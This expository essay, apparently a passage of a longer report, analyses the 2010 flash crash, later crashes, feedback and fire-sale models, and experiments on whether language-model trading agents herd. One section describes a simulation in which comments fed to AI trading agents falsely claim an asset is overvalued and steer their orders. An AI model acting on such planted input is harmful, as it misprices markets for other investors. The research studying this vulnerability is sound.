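The 1.3% is not a useful figure because it compares 20 minutes of selling with a whole day of trading, much of which was high-frequency traders buying and reselling. A better comparison leaves those traders out. In the 13 minutes before the pause, investors who were selling for longer than a few minutes sold just over 80,000 contracts more than they bought, while the equivalent buyers bought only about 50,000 more than they sold. Waddell & Reed sold 35,000 contracts, which was more than the gap of about 30,000, so if it had stayed out and everyone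 else had behaved the same, these investors would have bought slightly more than they sold.

CME's figure of 5% is harder to dismiss. The program aimed for 9% of volume but sold less than 5% because its target was based on the previous minute, so it fell behind when volume jumped. It could have started the slide while other traders did most of the selling at the end. CME is not neutral, since it runs the exchange and the seller was a customer, but nobody seems to have challenged the figure.

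In a survey in June 2010, over 80% of American financial advisers with private clients named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as primary contributors to the price swings on 6 May. Andrei Kirilenko, then at the CFTC, and three other economists could test this claim because they had confidential records showing which of more than 15,000 accounts was on each side of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May.

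In the final version of their study, published in 2017, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues first looked for accounts that bought and sold throughout the day but held little at any time. For example, an account's position at the end of the day could average no more than 5% of what it had traded. They labelled the 16 busiest of these accounts High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers, using only data from the three days before the crash so that the crash couldn't affect the labels. Then they compared changes in each group's holdings with changes in the price, second by second.

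On ordinary days the high-frequency accounts tended to buy in the seconds when the price was rising and sell when it was falling, and they did the same during the crash. The slower market makers normally did the opposite, buying as the price fell, but this pattern changed during the crash. The high-frequency accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never more than 1,500, so even in good conditions the two groups could have absorbed only a small part of a 75,000-contract sale.

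Earlier versions of the study were more critical of high-frequency traders. In the December 2010 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses "exacerbated market volatility". In a May 2014 draft, they explained that high-frequency traders are quick to take the last few contracts at the best price just before the price moves, which makes it move slightly sooner. This makes almost no difference in a calm market, but in a falling one it speeds up the fall and makes it riskier for slower market makers to stay in the market. The 2017 version drops that conclusion and treats the link between holdings and prices as a pattern, without making a claim about cause. It still reports that the high-frequency accounts sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause and that the price fell considerably further as they did.

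The fact that high-frequency traders traded as usual does not clear them, because selling into a falling price does little harm when there are plenty of other buyers but a lot when there are hardly any. These 16 accounts kept trading, though they resold what they bought, and this rules out the popular story that high-frequency traders keep markets liquid in good times and then withdraw.

**Broken links between markets.** Arbitrageurs normally connect a large seller of E-minis to buyers far beyond Chicago by buying the futures and selling equivalent shares. Menkveld and Yueshen argue in *A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* that this connection failed. If it did, Waddell & Reed was selling only to whoever was trading E-minis at that moment.

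Their evidence is that prices for the same thing on different exchanges drifted apart shortly before the crash. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) reports this for the E-mini and SPY, and for the 31 index shares that crashed hardest. For example, the price of 3M on the BATS exchange moved away from its price elsewhere just before it plunged. Bart Yueshen added in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the shares whose prices separated first were the first to crash. At the widest point, anyone could in principle have bought E-minis for over 1% less than the price of SPY, an enormous gap for two things that are practically the same. Using Waddell & Reed's trading data, the two economists estimated that the breakdown cost the company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or about 2% to 6% of the value of the sale.

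This seems to contradict the staff's account that arbitrageurs spread the fall from futures to shares, but the arbitrageurs may well have carried the selling to the stock exchanges at first and then stopped when prices moved too fast. The staff also thought that by the last 15 seconds the arbitrageurs were unable or unwilling to buy enough. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show whether the crash or the breakdown in arbitrage came first, because the first signs of a crash would make arbitrage riskier. Madhavan's *Exchange Traded Funds Market Structure and the Flash Crash* (2012) supports the general idea with a different method. It found that how widely trading was split between venues helped explain which prices moved most.

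In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from London. American prosecutors and the CFTC accused him of spoofing, which is placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can accept them. For example, a spoofer might see 600 shares for sale in an order book and offer 5,000 more at slightly higher prices. Programs that read the book may predict that the price will fall and sell more cheaply. The spoofer then buys from them and cancels the offer of 5,000.

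Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, according to Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016). He had to give up $12.9 million in profits. He also admitted the allegations in the CFTC's civil complaint (CFTC, 2016). The original charges carried up to 380 years in prison, but he helped the government identify other cheats, and in January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. By then, the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

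Sarao's plea settles that he spoofed, but it is much weaker evidence that he caused the crash, since no trial tested that claim. Terrence Hendershott, whose work on the New York Stock Exchange found benefits from algorithmic trading, gave the CFTC an affidavit suggesting that the build-up of sell orders linked to Sarao may have been partly responsible. Aldrich and colleagues later examined the order book at millisecond intervals. Sell orders had built up in the hour before the crash, but only at prices well away from the current one, and imbalances at those levels had almost no relationship with later price changes. They judged it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and found that the staff's explanation fitted the data. They couldn't rule out that some firms' programs were tracking those distant orders, because the firms have never published their code.

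On the evidence, the large order and the thin market were the most important causes. The broken links between markets probably made the fall deeper, and Sarao was at most a minor contributor. If a trader as small as he was could knock 1,000 points off the Dow, that would be more worrying than anything in the staff's account.

### Does it count as a failure of uncoordinated programs?

The flash crash of 2010 was largely a case of trading programs destabilising markets without coordination. Kirilenko and colleagues wrote in 2014 that it showed how "unrelated trading algorithms" in different markets could set off a crisis in all of them. Waddell & Reed's program sold in proportion to volume, as instructed. The high-frequency traders kept their holdings small, as they did every day. The market makers' programs stopped when prices moved too far, as designed. The firms didn't need to communicate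 for this to happen, and Waddell & Reed, whose order came first, was among the biggest losers.

Human decisions contributed to the crash, along with programs reacting to each other. A person chose to sell $4.1 billion of futures without a price limit on a bad afternoon for the market, and people kept many of the market makers' programs switched off while some companies' shares fell to a cent.

The SEC and the CFTC both had authority over what happened, but no official could have understood the problem and acted within four and a half minutes. The stock market had market-wide circuit breakers, rules that pause trading automatically when prices move too far, but the fall wasn't deep enough to trigger them. CME's five-second pause did take effect, and it applied to everyone trading E-minis at once. The price began to recover within seconds of the pause, and the agencies' staff gave it much of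 the credit.

Aldrich and colleagues are less sure. They noticed that reports of SPY trades reached the public later and later during the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could trust the data again. The staff did not think that delays were a main cause of the crash, and the pause is the simpler explanation, but the pause and the labelling happened too close together to separate their effects. The five-second pause in one market also did not prevent Accenture's share price from collapsing in another a few minutes later.

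As far as anyone outside the firms can tell, these were mostly programs following fixed rules. A modern agent would probably have done better in one respect, since a program that detected the price falling 3% in four minutes could have stopped selling and waited. But the market makers had good reason to withdraw, because prices were unreliable, exchanges might cancel trades and rivals were already leaving. A more capable program might have withdrawn sooner.

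### Later episodes

Similar things have happened since in shares, bonds, currencies and crypto. The table compares six of the best-known cases.

| Episode | Trigger | Amplifier | Depth | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | Faulty software update at one broker | Very little beyond the faulty program | More than 10% in dozens of shares | About 45 minutes | Knight stopped the program |
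| False Associated Press (AP) tweet, 23 April 2013 | Hackers posted a false report of explosions at the White House | Programs and people sold on the same headline | S&P 500 down about 1% | A few minutes | AP and the White House denied the report |
| US Treasuries, 15 October 2014 | None found; weak sales figures an hour earlier | Fewer offers in the order book, with very heavy trading | Ten-year yield down 0.16 percentage points and back (prices rose, then fell) | 12 minutes | No intervention; sellers returned |
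| Sterling, 7 October 2016 | Unclear; heavy selling at a very quiet hour | Automatic sell orders; banks stopped quoting prices | About 9% against the dollar | Mostly over in about 10 minutes | No intervention; buyers returned |
| European shares, 2 May 2022 | A Citigroup trader entered a wrong order | Few buyers on a British public holiday | Sweden's main share index down about 8% | A few minutes | The trader cancelled the rest of the order |
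| Crypto, 10 October 2025 | The US threatened new tariffs on China | Exchanges force-closed over $19 billion of positions held with borrowed money | Bitcoin down about 14%, many smaller coins far more | Worst within about an hour; recovery only partial | Forced selling ran its course |

The Knight Capital case is the least relevant to uncoordinated agents because it was an engineering failure at one firm. Knight's staff had installed new code on only seven of eight servers. The eighth ran an old routine that kept sending orders because it didn't register that earlier ones had gone through. Within 45 minutes Knight had made about 4 million unintended trades, and it lost more than $460 million. Knight bore most of the cost, while the traders on the other side profited. A competent check before the market opened would have prevented the failure.

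In 2022, the selling also began inside one firm, Citigroup. A trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked more than half of that, and the rest went to a program designed to sell gradually through the day. It sold about $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators later fined Citigroup £61.6 million for its weak controls. Spread across several countries, $1.4 billion is not a huge amount, and it was less than Waddell & Reed had sold by the time of the pause in 2010. The mistake started the selling, but it could take 8% off Swedish shares only because so few other traders were willing to buy that morning.

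In the AP case, the mistake came from outside the market. Traders and programs did not need to react to each other, because they had all read the same false report. The disruption was easy to end because somebody could say with authority that the White House was fine, whereas nobody can tell a market maker whether the others will stay in the market.

The Treasury and sterling episodes are the clearest failures of interaction. Five American agencies studied detailed records of the Treasury market, one of the most liquid in the world, and found no single cause, such as a mistaken order or news large enough to justify the move. Sterling fell just after midnight in London, when few people trade it. The fall set off automatic sell orders, and CME then paused trading in sterling futures. Many banks' programs used the futures price to guide their own prices, so when it disappeared they stopped offering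 to trade, and the pound fell further. A similar pause seems to have ended the crash of 2010, but this one probably made the fall worse because trading in the pound itself continued elsewhere.

In the crypto crash, unlike the others, the news was real, and at least part of the fall was a reasonable response to it. Much of the rest came from the exchanges' own programs. When a customer who has borrowed to buy a coin runs short of collateral, the exchange automatically sells the coin to protect itself, and every exchange was doing this at once. Market makers pulled back, as they had in 2010, and no authority could pause trading everywhere. On Binance, the largest exchange, USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents while it stayed close to a dollar on other venues. This was a much wider version of the gap Menkveld and Yueshen had found between the E-mini and SPY.

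## How does one sale grow into a crash?

In most of the crashes above, the first sale accounted for only part of the fall. The rest came from agents that reacted to the lower price by selling too, or by withdrawing their offers to buy. Each of these reactions makes sense for the individual agent.

### Three reasons to make a fall worse

Suppose a share drops from $100 to $99, and an agent that owns some can't find any news to explain it. Maybe a pension fund needed cash and the price will recover, or maybe somebody has learned that the company is in trouble and the share is heading for $80. Selling now gives up $1 in the first case and saves $19 in the second, so selling is the better bet if the chance of trouble is above 5%. Trend followers and stop-loss orders also sell when the price falls, without calculating these odds. The agent's sale lowers the price further, which looks to the next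 agent like more evidence of trouble.

Investors who borrowed to buy shares may have to sell them even if they expect the price to recover. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own, borrows $300 million and buys $400 million of shares. Its lender allows at most $3 of debt for each $1 of the fund's own money. If the shares fall 1%, they are worth $396 million. The fund still owes $300 million, so its own money is down to $96 million and it can owe at most $288 million. It has to sell $12 million of shares, about 3% of its holding, to repay the excess. An owner without debt could have kept all its shares after the same 1% fall.

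New money from investors would also solve the problem, but *Playing with Fire?* (2024), a mathematical study of banks in this position, points out that raising it is usually too expensive then. Selling saves the bank from penalties or liquidation, while everyone else who owns the same assets shares the loss from the lower price.

Market makers worry about trading with people who know more than they do. Suppose one seller in ten knows of bad news that will soon take 20 cents off a share. A market maker can't tell which sellers know, so it has to bid at least 2 cents below the current value to break even. If half the sellers know, it has to bid at least 10 cents below. At that price, sellers without news may prefer to keep their shares, which leaves the market maker buying mostly from the informed ones. *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024) explains that a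 classic model by the economists Glosten and Milgrom has a point beyond which no gap between buying and selling prices is wide enough for the market maker to break even.

A sharp price move can be a sign that informed traders are active. Fosset, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2019), in *Endogenous Liquidity Crises*, studied order-book records for futures on a European share index from September 2016 to April 2017. After prices had trended strongly up or down for about 15 minutes, the supply of standing offers tended to shrink over the next 50 seconds, because cancellations and trades removed more of them. The correlation was moderate, at about −0.3.

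### A simple feedback model

Suppose each 1% fall triggers sales that lower the price by a further *g*%. All three reactions raise *g*, because trend followers and indebted funds sell more after each fall, and each sale lowers the price more when market makers leave.

If *g* is 0.45, a fall of 1% triggers another of 0.45%, which triggers one of about 0.2%, then 0.09%, and so on. The total is 1 + *g* + *g*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *g*), or about 1.8%. If *g* is 0.9, the later falls are 0.9%, 0.81%, 0.73% and so on, and the total is 10%.

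| *g* | An initial fall of 1% ends at | Falls, including the first, until nine-tenths of that has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.25% | 2 |
| 0.45 | 1.8% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 22 |
| 0.95 | 20% | 45 |

Suppose 1,000 identical agents produce a *g* of 0.45. If another 1,000 owners install the same agent and the number of buyers stays the same, twice as many shares come up for sale after each fall, and *g* becomes 0.9. No agent has changed its behaviour, but the same bad morning now ends in a 10% fall instead of 1.8%. Hardly anyone would notice if *g* doubled from 0.1 to 0.2. A market's record of absorbing small shocks is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave after more agents arrive.

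If *g* is exactly 1, each fall triggers another just as large, and the price never settles. If *g* is above 1, each fall is larger than the last. With *g* at 1.2, the falls are 1%, 1.2%, 1.44% and so on. The formula no longer applies (it would give −5%), and only something outside the model can stop the price from falling.

Something usually stops the fall. The most important factor left out so far is buyers who return when an asset looks cheap, since their purchases offset some of the selling. Agents also run out of things to sell. If the trend followers and indebted funds own only enough shares to push the price down by 4%, a 1% fall can't end at 10%, whatever *g* is. *g* also changes as the price falls. It may be close to zero until the price reaches a level where many stop-loss orders or debt limits take effect, and then jump.

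### Measuring feedback in real markets

The nearest thing to a measurement of *g* is *n*, the average number of further price changes that each price change triggers, in a model where the rest have outside causes such as news. In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) fitted this model to 24 million price changes in the E-mini between 1998 and 2010. They estimated *n* at about 0.3 until 2000 and between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007, with a peak of 0.95 during the flash crash. It barely moved nine days before the crash, when a cut to Greece's credit rating caused a fall of similar size. We would expect this difference if news caused the earlier fall and the market's own reactions caused most of the later one.

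Unlike *g*, *n* counts price changes in both directions and ignores their size, so an *n* of 0.75 doesn't mean that a 1% fall ends at 4%. Researchers also disagree about the estimates of *n*. *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) reviews work by Hardiman and Bouchaud, who found that *n* had been close to 1 for the whole decade, which would mean that the spread of trading programs had not raised it.

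Some of the feedback may not exist. Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, examined eight heavily traded American shares, using the data feed that combines prices from all the exchanges. The feed often records one price move as two, less than a millisecond apart, and the model counts the second as a reaction to the first. Correcting this removed about two-thirds of the apparent feedback within one second. The E-mini trades on a single exchange, so this error can't explain Filimonov and Sornette's figures, but they later showed that other flaws in data and fitting can also make *n* look too high. *Stochastic Modelling of High-frequency (HF) Crypto Limit Order Book (LOB)* (2026) estimates that about 75% of bitcoin's price changes originate within the market, which may also be too high. Price changes do seem to trigger others, but nobody can yet say reliably how close a market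 is to the point at which these reactions would sustain themselves.

### All three reactions at once

*Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (Novotny, 2026) combines the three reactions in one simulated market with no outside shocks. It includes trend followers, 30 indebted holders and 10 market makers that withdraw when prices swing. The outcome depended on where the remaining traders, who include the buyers that the *g* model leaves out, placed their offers. When they placed them around the asset's true value, the market stayed calm, and no indebted holder had to sell, even when these holders owned $8 of the asset for each $1 of their own money. When they placed them around the latest price instead, forced sales triggered more forced sales, and one side of the order book was empty 66% of the time.

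Debt alone did not determine how bad things got. What mattered most was how far the price could fall before a holder had to sell. If a holder's assets are *L* times its own money, and the lender requires that money to be at least a share *m* of the assets, the distance is

(1/*L* − *m*) / (1 − *m*).

With *L* at 8 and *m* at 10%, the holder can withstand a price fall of 2.8% before being forced to sell. With *L* at 10 and *m* at 7.5%, it can withstand 2.7%. The simulated market did almost equally badly in both cases. If the lender in the first case raises *m* to 12%, the holder can withstand a fall of only 0.6%. A lender that demands more protection in a falling market therefore brings the next forced sale closer.

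The *g* model has a sharp boundary at 1, but Novotny's simulation didn't show one. The chance of a crisis rose gradually, from 25% to 100%, as traders paid less attention to value. Fosset and colleagues did find a sharp boundary in their simulation, where they varied how strongly traders cancelled offers after price moves. Neither simulation reproduces a particular real crash, so it is hard to say which is more realistic. Even a gradual rise in the odds might not give much warning, because most of Novotny's runs either stayed calm or collapsed.

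### Fire-sale games

Unlike these simple traders, the players in *Equilibria and Convergence in Fire Sale Games* (Bertschinger, Hoefer and colleagues, 2022) are fully rational and can anticipate each other. Each player, such as a bank or a fund, has debts, some assets it can't sell and some it can. It chooses what fraction of its saleable assets to sell to maximise its equity, which is what would remain after paying its debts. Its leverage, the assets it still holds divided by its equity, must stay below a limit. A player that can't meet the limit has to sell all its saleable assets.

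In one of the paper's examples, scaled up to millions of dollars, two banks each have $100 million of loans they can't sell, $50 million of shares and $125 million of debts. Each bank's equity is therefore $25 million, and its leverage (assets divided by equity) is 150/25 = 6, exactly the limit. Together the banks own all the shares, and the price falls in proportion to the amount they sell.

If both banks keep their shares, neither gains by selling, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if one sells everything, the price halves. The other bank's assets are then worth $125 million, the same as its debts, and it has to sell everything too. Once both have sold, neither can meet the limit by keeping its shares, so this is also an equilibrium, with each bank $25 million short of what it owes. As in the second market-maker game, the banks don't sell out of greed, since a bank that sells first ends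 up with no equity even if the other keeps its shares.

Now suppose one bank has sold by mistake. If it acts next, it takes back its sale, which the model allows, and both banks are fine. If the other bank acts next, it has to sell, and both are ruined. If they act at the same moment, the first takes back its sale while the other sells, and they keep swapping places forever.

More generally, Bertschinger and colleagues proved that at least one equilibrium exists if every seller receives the final price, or if early sales move the price more than later ones. One equilibrium is then best for every player, because each sells no more in it than in any other. If nobody has sold before a shock, the players converge on this equilibrium, whether they react together or in turn. From other starting points, three or more players selling in turn can cycle without converging.

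An equilibrium may not exist if later sales move the price more than earlier ones and sellers get some of their money at the earlier, higher price. This can easily happen when the order book has few buy orders far below the current price.

In an example with three players, one has to sell a little to meet its limit, and even in the best equilibrium this eventually forces all three to sell everything. When early sellers get better prices, a player may also sell more than it needs to, to get out before the others, as depositors do in a bank run. But self-interest can sometimes prevent a fire sale. In another example, a large holder gains by giving some of its shares to a weaker one, because this keeps the weaker one from having to sell.

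### From one asset to fifty

A fund that loses money on one asset may sell others, which can spread a crash to assets unrelated to the original problem. The 2025 review *Mapping Microscopic and Systemic Risks in TradFi and DeFi* describes a study of British banks and other institutions. The study found that stress tests can badly underestimate losses from fire sales if they ignore assets owned by more than one kind of institution.

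Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge (2018), in *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk*, simulated the process with 50 funds and 50 assets. Each asset had its own order book and a population of simple rule-based traders, modelled on the groups of accounts that Kirilenko and his colleagues had identified in the 2010 E-mini records. Market makers stopped trading if the price moved by more than 24 of its smallest steps in a minute, while buyers who traded on their estimate of the asset's value tolerated price moves of up to 70 steps. Anyone in distress sold up to 9% of the previous minute's volume, as Waddell & Reed had.

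The funds did nothing until their debts exceeded a limit relative to their own money. Then they sold some of everything they owned until they were back within the limit. Suppose one fund owns assets A and B, and another owns B and C. If A crashes, the first fund has to sell B as well. This lowers the price of B, which forces the second fund to sell C, although it never owned A.

Paulin and colleagues started each run, which covered about an hour and a half of trading, with a forced sale large enough to crash one asset. They counted any fall of 5% within five minutes as a flash crash. When funds had borrowed $3 for each $1 of their own and typically held half of the kinds of asset, the crash usually spread, and whenever it bankrupted more than 5% of the funds, it bankrupted all of them. Owning more kinds of asset didn't protect funds with that much debt, because it gave the crash more ways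 to spread. It did protect funds with $1.50 of debt per $1 of their own, and there were no such chains of bankruptcies when each of these funds held at least three-quarters of the kinds of asset.

These results depend heavily on how strict the lender is. In the unstable case, the lender demanded sales as soon as a fund's ratio of debt to its own money rose 1% above the starting level, which takes a fall of only 0.25% in the fund's portfolio. With a tolerance of more than 3%, crashes hardly spread. Paulin and colleagues had no data on what real lenders tolerate. Their model makes contagion easier by giving the funds no spare cash, but harder by leaving out arbitrage between markets, which carried the fall from futures to shares in 2010. The simulation shows that shared holdings and debt limits are enough to spread a crash, but not how often they would.

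### Why speed matters

Paulin and colleagues report that in the fastest cases, 80% of the affected assets had crashed five minutes after the first crash. But at their top speed of about 200 crashes a minute, 80% of 50 assets would crash in about 12 seconds, so one of these figures is probably wrong. Either would leave little time for anyone to work out what was happening and step in.

Buyers also need time to notice a lower price. In the simulation, high-frequency traders acted about three times a second, distressed sellers every ten seconds, and value-based buyers once a minute on average. If a forced sale takes ten minutes, nearly all of the value-based buyers will look at the market before it ends. If it takes six seconds, only about one in ten will. The others might have bought at the lower price, but the sale ends before they look. Trading pauses are meant to give these buyers time to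 arrive.

Selling quickly also drives away some of the buyers who do arrive. The simulated buyers would have kept trading through a fall of 80 price steps over an hour, but they stopped when the same fall happened within a minute. In tests with a single asset, crashes became more likely when the distressed seller placed orders more often, even with the same maximum order size. Two such sellers have exactly the same effect as one that trades twice as often, so adding identical agents also speeds up the selling.

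The *g* model doesn't include time, but adding it shows the same problem. With *g* at 0.9, nine-tenths of the damage happens in the first 22 falls. Buyers have about 22 minutes to return and bring *g* down if agents react once a minute, but only 22 seconds if agents react once a second.

But markets crashed long before trading was this fast. On 28 May 1962, American shares suffered a flash crash about as severe as the one in 2010, with human market makers and no high-frequency traders. Fosset and colleagues note that price moves that are very large relative to a market's normal swings have been about equally frequent over time. In recent decades, however, it has become more common for many assets to jump at once. Speed therefore doesn't seem to have made individual markets more prone to crashes, but it may help a crash spread before anyone can respond.

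The danger comes from sellers being faster than buyers, so faster buyers would help. An agent that could value an asset and buy it within a second might stop a fall before most investors knew about it. It would need money, and it would have to act on its own valuation even when every other agent seemed to be selling.

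## Do AI agents act alike enough to move a market together?

A fall in prices causes further falls only if many agents sell at about the same time. Whether AI agents would do that depends on how similar their decisions are, and even slight similarity makes a large difference.

### What a small correlation does

Suppose 400 agents trade the same share. Every minute, each one either buys or sells 100 shares, with equal probability. If they decide independently, most of their orders cancel out, and the gap between total purchases and total sales is typically about 2,000 shares. If all 400 always make the same choice, the gap is 40,000 shares.

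The cases in between depend on *r*, the correlation between any two agents' orders. It is 0 if one agent's order gives no clue to another's, and 1 if their orders always match. The spread of *N* agents' combined orders (their standard deviation, or typical distance from the average) is the spread of one agent's orders multiplied by

√(*N*(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)).

| *r* | How often two agents take the same side | Typical gap, in shares | Multiple of one agent's trade | Equivalent number of independent agents |
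|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2,000 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 12,800 | 128 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 28,300 | 283 | 2 |
| 1 | 100% | 40,000 | 400 | 1 |

With *r* at 0.1, two agents take the same side 55% of the time instead of 50%. That is hard to notice in a single pair, but 400 such agents produce a gap more than six times as large as independent agents would. The last column gives the equivalent number of independent traders, *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*). When *r* is 0.1, the 400 agents affect the market like about ten independent traders who each trade 40 times as much.

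Correlation also makes the typical gap grow faster as more agents arrive. Going from 400 to 800 agents raises it by 41% if the agents are independent, but by 99% if *r* is 0.1.

Agents' orders can match because the agents copy each other. Economists call this herding, which in the narrow sense means following others against one's own information. Orders can also match when agents don't observe each other but share a model, a data source or a design, and so tend to make the same mistakes. Researchers call such a population a monoculture. Agents with different opinions can also place matching orders because they follow the same safety rule, such as "sell half after a 15% loss". The market receives the same orders in each case, but an experiment that tests for one cause can easily miss the others.

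### Agents that don't follow the crowd

The best evidence that AI agents herd less than people comes from *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), by two economists in the US Federal Reserve system. They repeated with AI agents an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders take turns to buy, sell or do nothing, and each gets a private signal, white or blue, that is right 70% of the time. Everyone sees the earlier trades, and the price moves after each one. Before each turn, all the traders state what they would do with a white signal and with a blue one, so the researchers can tell whether the signal affects their decisions.

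In the first version, the price fully reflects what each trade reveals. It starts at 50 and rises to 70 after one purchase. If the next trader gets a bad signal, it cancels out the good signal behind that purchase, so the trader values the asset at 50 and should sell at 70. Traders always do best by following their own signals.

In the second version, following the crowd can be profitable. The price moves slowly because the market maker thinks there is only a 15% chance that the asset's value has changed. After two purchases, the price is still around 60. A trader who knows that the value has changed should value the asset at about 69 even after a bad signal, and should therefore buy.

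Hansen and Lee gave the same tasks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro, and averaged the results:

| | Professionals | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal, first version | 46% | 61% |
| Followed their own signal, second version | 51% | 97% |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal, first version | 19% | 9% |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal, second version | 12% | 0% |

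Even the 9% wasn't herding, because in all of those cases the agents traded against the crowd.

The agents' written explanations make their independence less reassuring, because it came partly from ignoring what earlier trades revealed. In nearly two-thirds of the explanations, the agent worked out the asset's value from its own signal alone, which always gives 70 or 30. In one session, the price had dropped to 15.52 after four sales, but an agent with a bad signal wanted to buy because it still valued the asset at 30.

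In the second version of the experiment, herding was the best choice in more than a third of decisions, but the agents never herded. After Hansen and Lee told them when herding was best, they herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A firm that adjusts its agents to make more money may therefore also teach them to herd.

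A different kind of failure appeared when a red signal meant good news and a green one meant bad news. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then bought on bad news and sold on good news every time. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. This weakness may disappear as models improve, but it shows how agents can all make the same mistake without imitating each other.

Several experiments have also tested whether AI traders produce bubbles. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used an asset that paid 0.4 or 1 each period, while cash earned 5% interest. At the end, the experimenters bought the asset back for 14. The average payment was 0.7, which is 5% of 14, so the asset was worth 14 throughout, and traders had enough information to work that out. People still form large bubbles in this setting. In 19 human markets, the average price was typically about 21 away from the true value. In markets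 of 20 identical agents, that distance was less than 1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, about 4 for Grok-2 and about 5 for GPT-3.5. Grok-2 produced a small but recognisable bubble and crash. When six models traded in one market, two out of three runs stayed near 14 and the third formed a bubble.

A year later, Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, tested fourteen language models in almost the same market and found that they behaved much more like people. The agents expected recent price rises to continue, and they sold winning investments while keeping losing ones. During bubbles, they wrote about chasing the trend and riding the bubble. They also acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors, who often expect a price rise but don't buy. Bubbles were smaller when the agents' instructions discouraged these habits and larger when the instructions encouraged them.

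The early finding that AI traders are calm therefore doesn't hold for all language models. It depends on the model and its instructions. If a broker gives all its customers' agents the same instructions, they could act alike in ways that testing the model alone wouldn't reveal.

### The same information, right or wrong

Each agent in Hansen and Lee's experiment got its own signal, but real trading agents mostly read the same prices and news. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading situations that differed in the gap between price and value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. They set aside the part of each model's orders that the price gap explained and compared what was left.

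The remaining parts were clearly correlated, and more strongly so between models that scored higher on general tests of ability. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging over more models reduced the variation only to about half that of a single model, which corresponds to an *r* of roughly 0.48. The table above shows that 400 agents with a similar correlation behave like about two independent traders.

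The part left over isn't necessarily error, because two good analysts may both react sensibly to the same trend or the same expert's view. Seven models give only 21 pairs, and the pairs overlap, so the link with ability rests on little data. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that owners can get independent agents simply by buying from different companies.

Ross and colleagues then put agents into a simulated market where the asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. The other traders bought and sold at random, while the agents saw a fairly accurate estimate of the value. The more random traders the agents replaced, the more closely the price followed the true value. The agents' agreement helped in this case because they agreed on roughly the right value.

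In another test, every agent read eight comments each round that all claimed the estimate was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. With only AI agents in the market, the average gap between price and value grew to between five and seven times the gap in a market of only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, moved the price in the right direction with only 42% of its orders. With neutral comments, all three models did so with every order.

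In a sense the market still worked, because if every trader believes that an asset worth 100 is worth 73, a price near 73 accurately reflects that belief. The only other traders in the simulation acted at random, so nobody could correct the price. A real market also has professional investors who do their own research and can profit from such a mistake. How far they would correct the price depends on how much money they have compared with the agents, and on whether they use the same models.

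### Thirty copies of one investor

AI agents that share a model and the same information won't necessarily make the same decision. *Ex Machina*, a May 2026 European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tested this with a simulated investment fund. Thirty of its 50 investors can each withdraw 1 unit of money now or stay until later. The fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 units to pay out 1, so each withdrawal costs those who stay.

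Suppose the fund's investments return 1.2 for each 1 invested. An investor who stays gets 1.2 if nobody withdraws, but about 0.79 if the other 29 all do. Staying is better if fewer than 20 of the others withdraw. As in the second market-maker game, the only reason to withdraw is fear that too many others will.

Anand and colleagues first used Q-learning agents, which always ended up acting together. They all withdrew if the investments returned less than about 1.12 and all stayed if they returned more.

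Then the researchers used 30 copies of a language model, DeepSeek R1, with identical instructions and the randomness setting at zero. When the return was in the range where the best choice depends on the others, the copies made different choices. Some stayed, on the reasoning that staying was best for everyone and so the others would stay too. Others withdrew, either to guard against the worst case or on the assumption that each investor was equally likely to stay or leave. Tiny numerical differences between runs apparently led the same model to reason differently.

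The disagreement disappeared when each copy got a slightly different private estimate of the return. All 30 now expected the others to withdraw below some cut-off, and worked out where it should be. This is the textbook solution to this kind of game, and some copies recognised it. At one level of return, 14 stayed and 16 withdrew, but only because their estimates differed. So the agents reasoned more alike when they had less information in common. In a real crisis nobody gives investors the equations, so they may not coordinate nearly as well.

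In another version, the fund either paid 2 or went bust and paid nothing, with the same average return as before. The change made no difference to the language-model agents, but the Q-learning agents withdrew far too often, even when staying was better whatever the others did.

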